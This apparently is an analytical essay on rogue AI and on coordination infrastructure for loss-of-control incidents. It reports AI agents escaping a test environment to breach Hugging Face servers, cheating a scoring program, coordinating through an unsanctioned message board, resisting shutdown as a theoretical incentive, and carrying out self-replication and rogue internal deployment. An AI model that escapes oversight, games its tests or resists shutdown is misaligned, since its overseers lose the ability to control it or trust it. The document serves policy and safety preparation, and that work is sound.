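# Preparing human coordination for rogue AI: the arguments for and against

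## What rogue AI and coordination infrastructure mean

Companies are building AI systems that work on their own for increasingly long periods, and some researchers and officials expect that one of these systems, or a large group of them, will eventually act outside human control. Supporters of preparing a collective response want plans, legal powers and lines of communication in place beforehand, like those countries keep for epidemics and earthquakes. Some critics doubt that any plan would work against a sufficiently capable system. Others would rather spend the effort on making AI safe in the first place, or think that rogue AI is the wrong threat to focus on.

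Rogue AI was a question for specialists until July 2026, when AI models under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, the models were looking for secret information that would help them in the test. Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of the big AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, warned that a more capable swarm of such systems could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months if capabilities kept accelerating without enough guardrails.

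Some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. Governments therefore have to decide how much to prepare for something whose likelihood, nature and timing are uncertain.

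### Basic vocabulary

The systems in question are mostly general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. Each is built around a model, a program whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, determine how it turns inputs into outputs. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight, using tools and taking actions such as creating files, browsing the web or handing tasks to other agents. Compute means the chips, software and data centres needed to train or run a model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot monitor every copy.

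Physically, a rogue AI would be a set of weights running on somebody's computers. Many proposals for stopping one are essentially ways to find its copies or cut off the machines, networks and power they depend on.

### Rogue AI, misuse and malfunction

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own course of action and that no person or organisation controls. It need not be malicious or conscious. A system with aims that its developers never intended is not rogue while they can still confine it and switch it off. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but that good enough safeguards may also keep a misaligned system under control.

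Newspapers use "rogue" more loosely. In The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it was given. By that definition, an AI office assistant that tidies a folder without being asked has gone rogue.

In misuse, a person directs the harm. For example, Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used the company's AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. But misuse can overlap with rogue AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the possibility that people deliberately release a highly autonomous system. The release would be misuse, and the result might be a rogue AI. An attacker can also hijack somebody else's agent by hiding instructions in a web page. US agencies don't count that as a "control incident". The National Law Review's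 *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this official term covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed.

Ordinary malfunction is much more common than rogue AI. A chatbot cites a court case that does not exist, or tells a bereaved passenger about a reduced fare that the airline never offered. People can lose money or come to harm this way, but the system is not pursuing a course of action and does not resist correction. Bengio and colleagues also classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside reliability failures like these, so the difference is in what happens when people intervene. An opinion piece on military AI, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, describes four stages of escalation: an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention, and finally a system that no one can bring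 back under control. Rogue AI begins at the third stage, when intervention fails, whereas the invented court case belongs to the first.

Official categories do not always follow these distinctions. *AI Incident Response*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed putting misuse and malfunction in one category and attacks on AI systems in another. That makes sense for a cybersecurity team, which mainly needs to know whether the AI was attacked or caused the problem. It is less useful for working out whether there is someone to arrest, because it groups misuse by people with malfunctions.

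### Two definitions of loss of control

A rogue AI could cause a loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Their glossary has a slightly different wording, "no clear path to regaining control". If the only way to regain control were to shut down every large data centre in the world, the path might be clear but extremely costly, so the situation would meet the first definition but not the glossary's.

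People can lose control of AI without any AI going rogue. They might passively cede control by handing over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back, and the Singapore Consensus counts this as loss of control too. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, which arises from overdependence or from many systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works to undermine human control. Its example of the adversarial kind is rogue AI.

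The research organisation RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, in which loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition doesn't depend on how hard it is to regain control.

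Whether the Hugging Face breach counts depends on which definition is used. The breach, which lasted about two and a half days, fits RAND's definition if "potentially catastrophic" is read generously, because OpenAI's oversight plainly failed to constrain its agents and nobody intended the consequences. It does not fit Bengio and colleagues' definition, because the intrusion ended without extreme cost to anyone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had this breach in mind when he told an audience in November 2026, "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Someone who uses the narrower definition can accept every fact Russell cites and still reject his claim.

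Other definitions are even broader. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published by Apollo Research, collects a range of them. One comes from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which lists several kinds of behaviour, any of which appears to be enough. The first is an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, might include the chatbot that invented a court case. Stix and colleagues concluded that loss of control is better treated as a matter of degree. They reviewed 130 works, drew out 12 concrete scenarios, and placed each by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop), which produced three bands. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain; the Hugging Face breach would presumably go here. "Bounded" loss of control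 does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction.

If the definition is too loose, officials will raise alarms over minor failures, a danger that Stix and colleagues point out, and the public will stop listening. But the narrow definition is hard to apply early, because nobody knows when an incident starts how difficult it will be to regain control. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and a definition that depends on how difficult recovery turns out to be cannot supply them. The narrow definition is still better for a debate about preparation, because that debate is about emergencies that people could not easily undo. Smaller events can be called "control incidents."

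### The four parts of coordination infrastructure

Coordination infrastructure is the standing institutions, plans, channels, legal powers and tools that let separate groups of people detect a shared danger and act on it together. Unless these exist before a crisis, Mengesha observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the parties will have the critical conversations for the first time in the middle of it, or go into them without knowing how the others reason. Other fields have long had such arrangements. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian worker with five years in emergency response lists what those fields' systems have in common, including legal frameworks, standardised incident reporting, early warning, operational protocols and trusted communications. For AI, the infrastructure has four parts.

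*Shared detection and reporting* lets one group learn what another has seen. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. Both work better when everyone is looking for the same signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned) and the manipulation of human operators. Somani and colleagues note that detection currently relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders.

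*Plans and authority to respond* determine who may order which actions, and when. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. That listing does not by itself establish who may shut down which data centres. A full plan would cover containment, which stops an out-of-control system from operating and spreading freely, and circuit breakers, which automatically halt or disconnect systems once a danger passes a set threshold. Responding across borders is harder because treaties take years, too long for an incident that may unfold within hours. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests relying partly on international bodies that can act within their existing mandates without waiting for states to agree. One such body could be the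 Financial Stability Board, whose crisis arrangements could extend to financial shocks caused by AI.

*Hardened infrastructure* means power grids, computer networks and supply chains that can withstand damage from either the AI system or efforts to stop it. Segmented networks and offline backups, which Bengio and colleagues list among defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, would help against attacks by the system. Switching off networks or power to stop the system also does enormous damage, and Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to order a shutdown when they know that food, medicines and electricity supplies would survive it. Hardened infrastructure is also useful apart from rogue AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience because damaging AI incidents of many kinds may become a persistent feature of life.

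*The general capacity to reach and verify agreements* has the least to do with AI. Rivals often want the same outcome but fail to get it because none of them will move alone. AI companies' own staff and executives have asked the US government to help coordinate a slowdown because, as Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* explains, a company that paused by itself would fall behind. A joint pause would solve this problem only if each company could check that the others were keeping to it, and the same is true of two governments that agree to shut down data centres. Mengesha draws on older regimes for ways to build this capacity. The International Health Regulations oblige states to report outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard classification of nuclear incidents, so that nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency.

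### How this differs from technical safety work

Technical safety work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems themselves safe. It includes alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and testing, and developers and researchers do most of it. Coordination infrastructure concerns the groups of people around those systems, including many that will never train a model, such as grid operators and health ministries.

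Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies rely almost entirely on prevention, and that even prevention that is around 99% reliable is unlikely to guarantee full containment in complex systems. Mengesha grants that prevention still dominates the expected-value calculation for existential risk. The open question is where additional effort would do the most good.

In practice, the two kinds of work overlap. Somani and colleagues say that containing a loss of control will require advances in technical safety. An agreement among companies to slow down would be purely coordination, but its purpose would be to prevent the emergency.

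### The four positions

People who want to *prepare now* hold that prevention will fail at some point and that nobody can improvise a response when it does. Stix and colleagues argue that society would need emergency plans even if researchers solved alignment, because malfunctions could still set off a loss of control.

The objection that *preparation would be insufficient* draws on admissions by people who plan for rogue AI. Somani and colleagues accept that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Gruetzemacher holds that a response plan has no role if regaining control is impossible, and that the only useful work in that case is hardening done beforehand.

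Others object that emergency planning takes money and skilled people away from technical safety work, which could be a bad trade if prevention matters as much as Mengesha concedes.

Finally, some think *rogue AI is the wrong threat*, partly because of doubts about the evidence. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies and rated loss of control only "weakly plausible", a judgment of the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. They caution regulators against diverting resources from better-documented risks, but also against dismissing this one. Others object more bluntly that the term misplaces blame. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, a scholar of technology law writes: "AI agents don’t go rogue. That’s something only humans do." On this view, calling AI "rogue" obscures the failure of companies that could have set limits on their software and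 did not.

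## How an AI system could come to act outside human control

An AI system gets out of human control only if several conditions hold at once. Bengio and colleagues list three: the system must have capabilities that could undermine its overseers, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the chance. Evaluators of AI companies call roughly the same conditions means, motive and opportunity. For example, a badly misaligned customer-service chatbot with no access to new servers has no opportunity to copy itself to them.

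Whether AI systems have the capabilities to escape human control is mostly a question that measurement can answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judged in August 2026 that these capabilities were still insufficient for a loss of control, but it cited a report that Bengio and colleagues published in February, months before the Hugging Face breach. People argue more about motive, because it isn't obvious why a program would resist its operators.

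### Deliberate creation, flawed goals and competition

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, described several ways an AI system could come to act outside human control. He reasons that brains are biological machines, so a machine could in principle match human intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would then overtake people, because it could run many copies of itself, pool what they learned and read most of the internet. If it also pursued goals that did not reliably include human well-being, Bengio would call it "potentially rogue", meaning that it could behave in catastrophically harmful ways. He argues that someone could build such a system once the principles are known, but he does not claim that anyone will.

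The simplest route is for somebody to build a rogue AI on purpose. People who want to kill on a huge scale usually lack the means, and a public recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means. This route requires a willing person, a usable recipe, enough hardware, and safeguards that the person can remove. It fails if the most capable models stay out of reach or are too expensive to run. Even if it succeeds, the result is misuse, not an AI outside human control, for as long as the builder stays in charge.

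An AI system with flawed goals can cause harm even if nobody intends it. Bengio imagines asking an AI to fix climate change and getting a virus that kills much of humanity, because people were the main obstacle and the instructions were unclear about harm. Corporations are a more familiar example of flawed goals. Society wants useful goods from them but gives them the cruder target of profit within the law, and some pollute and pay the fine because that is cheaper. Bengio also describes "wireheading", in which a system finds a way to give itself reward. Keeping that reward flowing could then override everything its designers wanted.

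Competition makes both routes more likely. Companies and armed forces gain from systems that act with less supervision, so they keep the versions that perform best and others copy them. Bengio compares this to evolution, with thousands of engineers producing variations and the market or the battlefield selecting among them, so that autonomy increases without anyone having chosen it. Rules that removed the advantage of running systems with less supervision would stop this process. Bengio suggested banning autonomous systems more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, but the industry passed that level long ago.

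### The resource-seeking argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost any goal, flawed or not, would lead an AI system to resist being switched off and to seek more computers. Omohundro wrote that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. It would do so because it cannot win games while switched off, and more computing power would help it win more of them. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

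The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised the idea as *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that a few subgoals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that support part of this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains them with a small virtual world. An agent can shut down permanently or enter a room on the left or right, and each room contains several states that it can move between. If shutdown earns a reward of 3 at every step, while the best states on the left earn 2 and the best on the right earn 1, the agent shuts down. If we swap the rewards so that shutdown earns 1 and a state on the right earns 3, it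 goes right. Because only one of the states is shutdown, shuffling the rewards at random will usually put the highest one in a state the agent can reach only by staying on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best course of action starting from *s*. R(s) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is the average over possible rewards, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. Turner and colleagues proved that when one state offers more options than another, at least as many shuffles of the rewards make it more powerful than the other as make it less powerful.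 Under certain conditions, actions that keep more options open also tend, in the same sense, to be the best ones. Permanent shutdown leaves no options, so agents with most sets of rewards would avoid it. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

Thorstad thinks the argument fails at the conjecture. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank to get it, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. To get from "power is useful" to "AI systems will disempower humanity", someone has to show that the systems would pursue power to that extreme and that nothing else they value would outweigh it. The theorems don't show this, because "power" in them means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent whose goal is to save the whales could have plenty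 of it.

The counting is also questionable. An agent acts on the values it actually has, so the proportion of shuffled versions that favour staying on matters only if training picks values roughly as shuffling does. Thorstad suggests replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most agents would choose Dreamland because it has the most options. Either this is right and the danger has an easy fix, or it is absurd, because having many trivial options is hardly better than being off, and counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

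*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise concludes that instrumental convergence gives reason to expect catastrophic resistance to shutdown only when combined with strong extra premises. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to critics of this kind with a simpler argument that needs no counting. If a goal takes time to achieve, being shut down early makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. The paper concedes that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction", because it shows the direction of the pressure to avoid shutdown but not its size.

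That seems about right. A system with an unfinished task has some reason to keep running, and nobody has shown in theory that this reason is strong enough to override what else the system has learned. But Thorstad's grounds for reassurance are weaker than the objections to the theorems. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a chatbot, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model can recognise an atrocity when someone describes one, but it is little evidence of what an agent will do hours into a difficult task, when the shortcut is a small breach of the rules and nobody is asking about ethics.

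### Training that rewards finishing the task

A more modest explanation of motive, which requires no grand goal or theorem, is that training can reward cheating. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, developers reward models for aggressively finding any way to solve problems, or more precisely, to convince people that they have solved them. When a problem is very hard, cheating is often the easiest way to convince people. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

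An AI agent could come to act outside human control when a developer gives it a task that is hard or impossible to do honestly, but that it can complete by breaking a rule, such as by using unauthorised computing power or tampering with the scoring. The agent takes this shortcut because earlier training rewarded similar ones that the graders missed. Better grading would prevent this, but punishing bad behaviour might not, because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out, it could reward power-seeking that is discreet or that happens where nobody is watching closely.

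The Hugging Face breach fits this account better than it fits Bengio's more dramatic routes. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents spent days trying to get a scoring program to accept their cheats. Cheating to pass a test gives an agent no evident reason to keep resisting people once the test is over, so this account is better at explaining how an incident could start than how it could last. But an agent whose task runs for months would have reason to avoid interruption for that whole time.

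### A rogue deployment inside a developer

Whatever its motive, an AI system may have its best opportunity to act outside human control inside the company that built it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains why a developer's own systems are a likely place for an AI system to start acting outside human control. Companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did, and Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before announcing it. During that time, few outsiders examine the model, and it may have access to the company's code and training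 systems, and even to its own weights. As companies automate more of their research, models will need more of this access and will work faster than people can check what they do.

For a rogue deployment to matter, an agent must first start unauthorised work on computers it can already use. That work must go unnoticed among everything else the company is running. The agent must then either withstand efforts to remove it or make a change that lasts. Delaney and colleagues are particularly concerned that a model could sabotage research by corrupting the data or code used to train its successors, because the effects could compound and be hard to detect. The attempt can fail at any of these steps. Narrower permissions would make unauthorised work harder to start, good monitoring would catch it, and a company that finds unauthorised agents on its own machines can switch the machines off.

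METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that in early 2026 agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected agents to be able to make them substantially more robust within months. METR saw far more than outsiders usually do, including the models' raw written reasoning, but the terms favoured the companies, any of which could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information.

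### Copies that escape and replicate

If a model's weights leave the company, switching off the company's machines no longer stops the model. METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the term *autonomous replication and adaptation* (ARA) for this threat in July 2023, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines ARA by four abilities. The system can make money through freelance work or crime, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

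Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape out of the four, because somebody might leak or steal the weights, and then the system would not need to break out. Delaney and colleagues similarly note that employees could copy a model out of the company themselves. So this scenario can begin without the AI having a misaligned motive, although the copies are not rogue while a thief still controls them.

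Kinniment and colleagues tested four simple agents, built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on 12 tasks chosen to be easier than real self-replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent, told to obtain a student's university password with a fraudulent email, researched a different person with the same name. The testers overrode the models' refusals to act unethically because they were measuring ability, not inclination. The results are now of historical interest, but that distinction still matters because a model may be able to replicate without being disposed to do so.

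Kinniment and colleagues were worried about scale. A developer can test what one copy of an AI system does in an afternoon, but nobody can easily put a limit on what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years. The copies could spend what they earn on making more copies or training better successors, and even crude crimes such as blackmail would do serious damage at that scale.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes self-replicating agents that people release on purpose from agents that replicate on their own initiative, which face extra barriers. It predicts that those barriers will fall as smaller open-weight models improve and large ones become cheaper to run. Renting computers is one obstacle, since Bengio and colleagues reported in February that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for cloud services. A copy could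 avoid these checks by breaking into computers, but the owners might discover it. People also disagree about whether humans could shut down an established population of copies.

### A capable system inside critical infrastructure

An AI system could act outside human control without escaping if people have already connected it to something important. Stix and colleagues describe how a series of ordinary decisions could lead to this. As AI improves, companies and governments come under pressure to use it in work that is currently too complex or sensitive for it. They give it more *affordances*, meaning ways to affect the world, and more *permissions* to use them. Eventually society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong.

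An AI system might act outside human control because it is misaligned or because it malfunctions. Solving alignment would remove only the first cause, so Stix and colleagues consider it highly likely that society will face a loss-of-control threat at some point. They set no time limit on this claim and give no probability for any particular scenario, so their argument is more persuasive as an account of where the danger comes from than as a forecast.

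The chain of events depends on what people allow the system to do, so they can break it without understanding the system's goals. They can keep AI out of certain jobs, or give it only the permissions a job needs. For example, an AI that forecasts electricity demand does not need the ability to cut off a city's power. But these limits cost money and slow work down, and a capable system might persuade a poorly informed operator to relax them.

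### Many interacting agents

In the fourth scenario, no individual system has to intend harm. Gruetzemacher gives the example of automated systems that compete for a resource, such as energy or ready cash in financial markets, and exhaust it before people can step in. Each system reacts sensibly to what the others have just done, but the reactions amplify one another faster than anyone can follow. Stock markets have had "flash crashes" of this kind, in which automated trading drives prices down within minutes.

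This chain of events requires many connected agents acting faster than people can supervise them. Cutting the connections ends it, because no adversary is trying to get around the cut. Humans would have lost control without a rogue AI, though real events may not fit this description so neatly. The agents in the Hugging Face breach ran in separate test environments, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. The breach therefore involved both interaction among many agents and rule-breaking.

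### Gruetzemacher's scenario matrices

Gruetzemacher sorts scenarios like these into two grids, one for adversarial loss of control and one for accidental. One axis of both grids is *entrenchment*, which is how deeply the AI has become part of infrastructure. The other axis is the system's strategic capability in the adversarial grid, and how fast events move and how tightly the systems are coupled in the accidental grid.

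| | Low entrenchment | High entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial, more capable** | *Self-exfiltration window*: a capable system has just broken free but has no backup copies or infrastructure yet | *Rogue AI*: a sophisticated system is deeply embedded and actively resists control |
| **Adversarial, less capable** | *Nuisance rogue*: a system resists shutdown but is not hard to contain | *ARA swarm*: many modestly capable copies are spread over cloud services and personal devices |
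| **Accidental, faster** | *Cascade event*: a failure spreads between systems faster than people can oversee it | *Emergent autonomous dynamics*: embedded systems reinforce one another across several kinds of infrastructure |
| **Accidental, slower** | *Sub-loss of control*: oversight has weakened but is easy to restore | *Slow capture*: people gradually come to depend on AI and lose the skills to do without it |

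Gruetzemacher uses "rogue AI" more narrowly than usual, for only the worst adversarial cases. The small rogue deployments that METR thought plausible in early 2026 would be "nuisance rogues." A more capable system that copied its weights outside its developer's systems would pass through the "self-exfiltration window," and what it became next would depend on how capable it was. Replicating copies of modest ability would be an "ARA swarm." A capable system running a power grid is a "rogue AI" if it is misaligned, but an "accidental grid" if it only malfunctions. Interacting agents begin as a "cascade event" and become "emergent autonomous dynamics" if infrastructure already depends on them.

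The grids are useful for planning, but the boundaries between their categories are unclear. For instance, Gruetzemacher describes a cascade event as spreading across "loosely coupled" systems, although its cell is supposed to represent tight coupling. A responder might also have trouble telling in the first hour whether an incident was adversarial or accidental. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that this judgment is important but leaves the method for making it to later work.

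### How much time each scenario leaves

A swarm of modestly capable copies probably leaves the most time for a collective response, because the copies have to find money and computers before they can multiply. No single company or country could remove them all, since they run on machines that belong to many owners. Delay could still make them harder to remove, because there may be more copies in more places every week.

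A rogue deployment inside a developer may also leave time to respond, but mainly for the developer. Other groups become important if the developer hides the problem, if the sabotage has reached models they use, or if the weights get out. Gruetzemacher describes the self-exfiltration window as narrow. A response that several governments had to negotiate first would probably come too late, but one that companies and cloud providers had agreed on beforehand might be in time.

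Nearly all the time people have to protect critical infrastructure comes before an emergency. Connecting AI to power grids and banks will take years, and people can set limits at each step. Once a capable system is entrenched and working against them, it may control the networks they need to respond. One possible exception is a system that is about to be replaced, which Gruetzemacher suggests might take significant risks. If it acted against people too early, they would be warned while they could still do something about it.

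A fast cascade would leave people no time to discuss a response. Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents could unfold this quickly, so automatic circuit breakers would have to act, and people would have to agree in advance when they should trip. Slow capture, the gradual loss of human influence, would give people years to respond, but they might never declare an emergency.

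## The case for building coordination capacity in advance

In most of these scenarios, people's chances of keeping or regaining control depend on what they set up beforehand. The main arguments for preparing now rest on different premises, so someone can reject one argument and still accept the others.

### Prevention may fail

Stix and colleagues compare their "state of vulnerability" to sitting on a powder keg, because a spark would be enough to cause a loss of control. They think society will probably reach this state. People might create it by giving AI too much access, or an AI system might create it, for example by exploiting a security flaw to get unauthorized computing power.

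The cause could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which a system simply stops working as intended. For example, when users asked GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, what a certain rare string of letters referred to, the models explained the word "distribute". A fault like that is harmless in a chatbot, but an equally unforeseen fault in a system that runs a power grid might cause failures in everything connected to it.

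This is why solving alignment would not end the danger. Stix and colleagues write that in a state of vulnerability, "every deployment is a roll of the dice". Even a perfectly aligned system would have to run without a serious fault for as long as people used it, and nobody could prove beforehand that it would, because people usually discover such faults only when they happen. The risk also changes whenever someone upgrades the system, gives it new permissions or moves it to a new job, so past good behaviour is only limited reassurance.

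The argument depends on the risk staying high for a long time. If the chance of a loss of control were 1% every year, it would add up to about 40% over 50 years. But if engineers halved the risk each year, the total would stay below 2% forever. Stix and colleagues doubt that the risk will fall so steadily, mainly because AI will become more capable and businesses will want to give it more access. They don't show that these pressures will outweigh improvements in safety. They apply the precautionary principle where safety can't be proved, and assume that a failure will eventually happen. That assumption is a sensible basis for planning, but it isn't evidence that a failure is likely.

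Malfunction and misalignment also call for different preparations. A faulty system doesn't try to stop people from disconnecting it, so backups and a manual way to run the grid might be enough. A misaligned system might hide copies of itself. Someone who worries only about malfunctions has good reason to support hardened infrastructure, but much less reason to support plans for tracking down escaped models.

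Stix and colleagues would prefer that society never reach a state of vulnerability. If it does, they recommend holding the danger in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring, limits on what AI systems can do, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out. They admit this will be difficult. If nothing has gone wrong, people may not know whether their safeguards are working or a fault just hasn't occurred yet.

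### Nobody has enough reason to pay

Even people who agree that prevention may fail might not prepare, because each can leave the expense to someone else. Mengesha calls the result the "coordination gap". AI companies, infrastructure operators and regulators have no shared vocabulary for failures that spread across sectors, no agreed way to escalate a warning, and little idea of what the others would do in an emergency. Companies' safety policies commit them to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But Mengesha points out that these policies have no explicit triggers for messier situations, such as a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to make itself more capable.

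Mengesha thinks the gap persists because the benefits of closing it are spread widely while a few groups bear the costs. Suppose a system for tracing escaped copies of a model would cost 10 and be worth 3 to each of five companies. A company that bought it alone would lose 7, so none would buy it, even though the five together would get 15 worth of protection for 10. They could split the bill, but each would do even better by letting the others pay.

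| Who pays | Result for each payer | Result for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| One company pays 10 | Loses 7 | Gains 3 |
| All five pay 2 each | Gains 1 | (none) |
| Four pay 2.50 each | Gains 0.50 | Gains 3 |
| Three pay 3.33 each | Loses 0.33 | Gains 3 |

The deal survives if one company drops out. If a second follows, the other three would be paying more than the protection is worth to them, and the deal would collapse. A regulator could prevent this by making all five pay.

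The example assumes that companies benefit whether or not they pay. This holds for a system for tracing escaped models, but less so for monitoring inside a company, which mostly protects that company's own machines and reputation. The example also assumes that nobody values the protection at more than 10. A large country might, and could then profitably pay for everything itself. So the argument explains gaps between companies, or between countries, better than it explains why a rich government hasn't prepared. A simpler explanation for that may be that governments have long been reluctant to spend scarce money on protection against threats that may never materialise, as noted in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos helped to fund.

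Companies also have reasons to avoid firm plans. Moving fast brings them customers and market share, while much of the benefit of caution goes to other people. A written commitment to act when a threshold is crossed limits what managers can do later and weakens their bargaining position with regulators. Companies also risk choosing the wrong threshold. If it is too low, false alarms make people stop listening, and if it is too high, damage builds up unnoticed.

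Uncertainty can make cooperation harder. Mengesha cites research by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg on games in which players must jointly contribute enough to avert a climate catastrophe. When the players didn't know where the dangerous threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. Nobody knows how much protection against rogue AI would be enough, so the same could happen. The experiments are a better guide to what might happen between countries than within one, because a government can force the companies in its territory to contribute, while nobody can force a group of rival states to do so.

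Mengesha's remedy takes fairly little effort. Companies, infrastructure operators and regulators would tell one another in advance what they would do in particular situations and why. Each would then know what to expect from the others, although any of them could still free-ride.

### Precedents from nuclear safety, disease and infrastructure

Other fields have built institutions to deal with similar problems. In the United States, each sector of critical infrastructure has a lead federal agency that regularly brings its owners and operators together. The reporting deadlines in the International Health Regulations apply even when the facts are unclear, so that everyone learns of a possible outbreak at about the same point. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear scale gives everyone the same terms for describing a nuclear event. These arrangements settle beforehand who tells whom,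 in what terms, and who calls the meeting, and none of them relies on perfect prevention.

Mengesha gives three reasons why these older institutions may not carry over easily to AI. First, AI incidents have blurry boundaries. A nuclear accident happens at a nuclear plant, but an AI failure might begin as a cyberattack and end by disabling the safety systems of a biology laboratory, and it isn't obvious which agency should lead. Second, AI incidents may be too fast and too severe for institutions to learn by trial and error, as the older ones did. Third, the older institutions had decades to build trust, usually after a disaster had persuaded governments to act. Governments adopted the nuclear scale in 1990, four years after Chernobyl, and rewrote the health regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. This history is good evidence that countries can prepare for another disaster once they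 have had one, but weaker evidence that they will prepare before the first.

Another difference is that a misaligned AI system might read the response plan and work around it, whereas a virus can adapt only by evolving. For that part of the problem, counter-terrorism and cybersecurity are probably closer precedents than public health.

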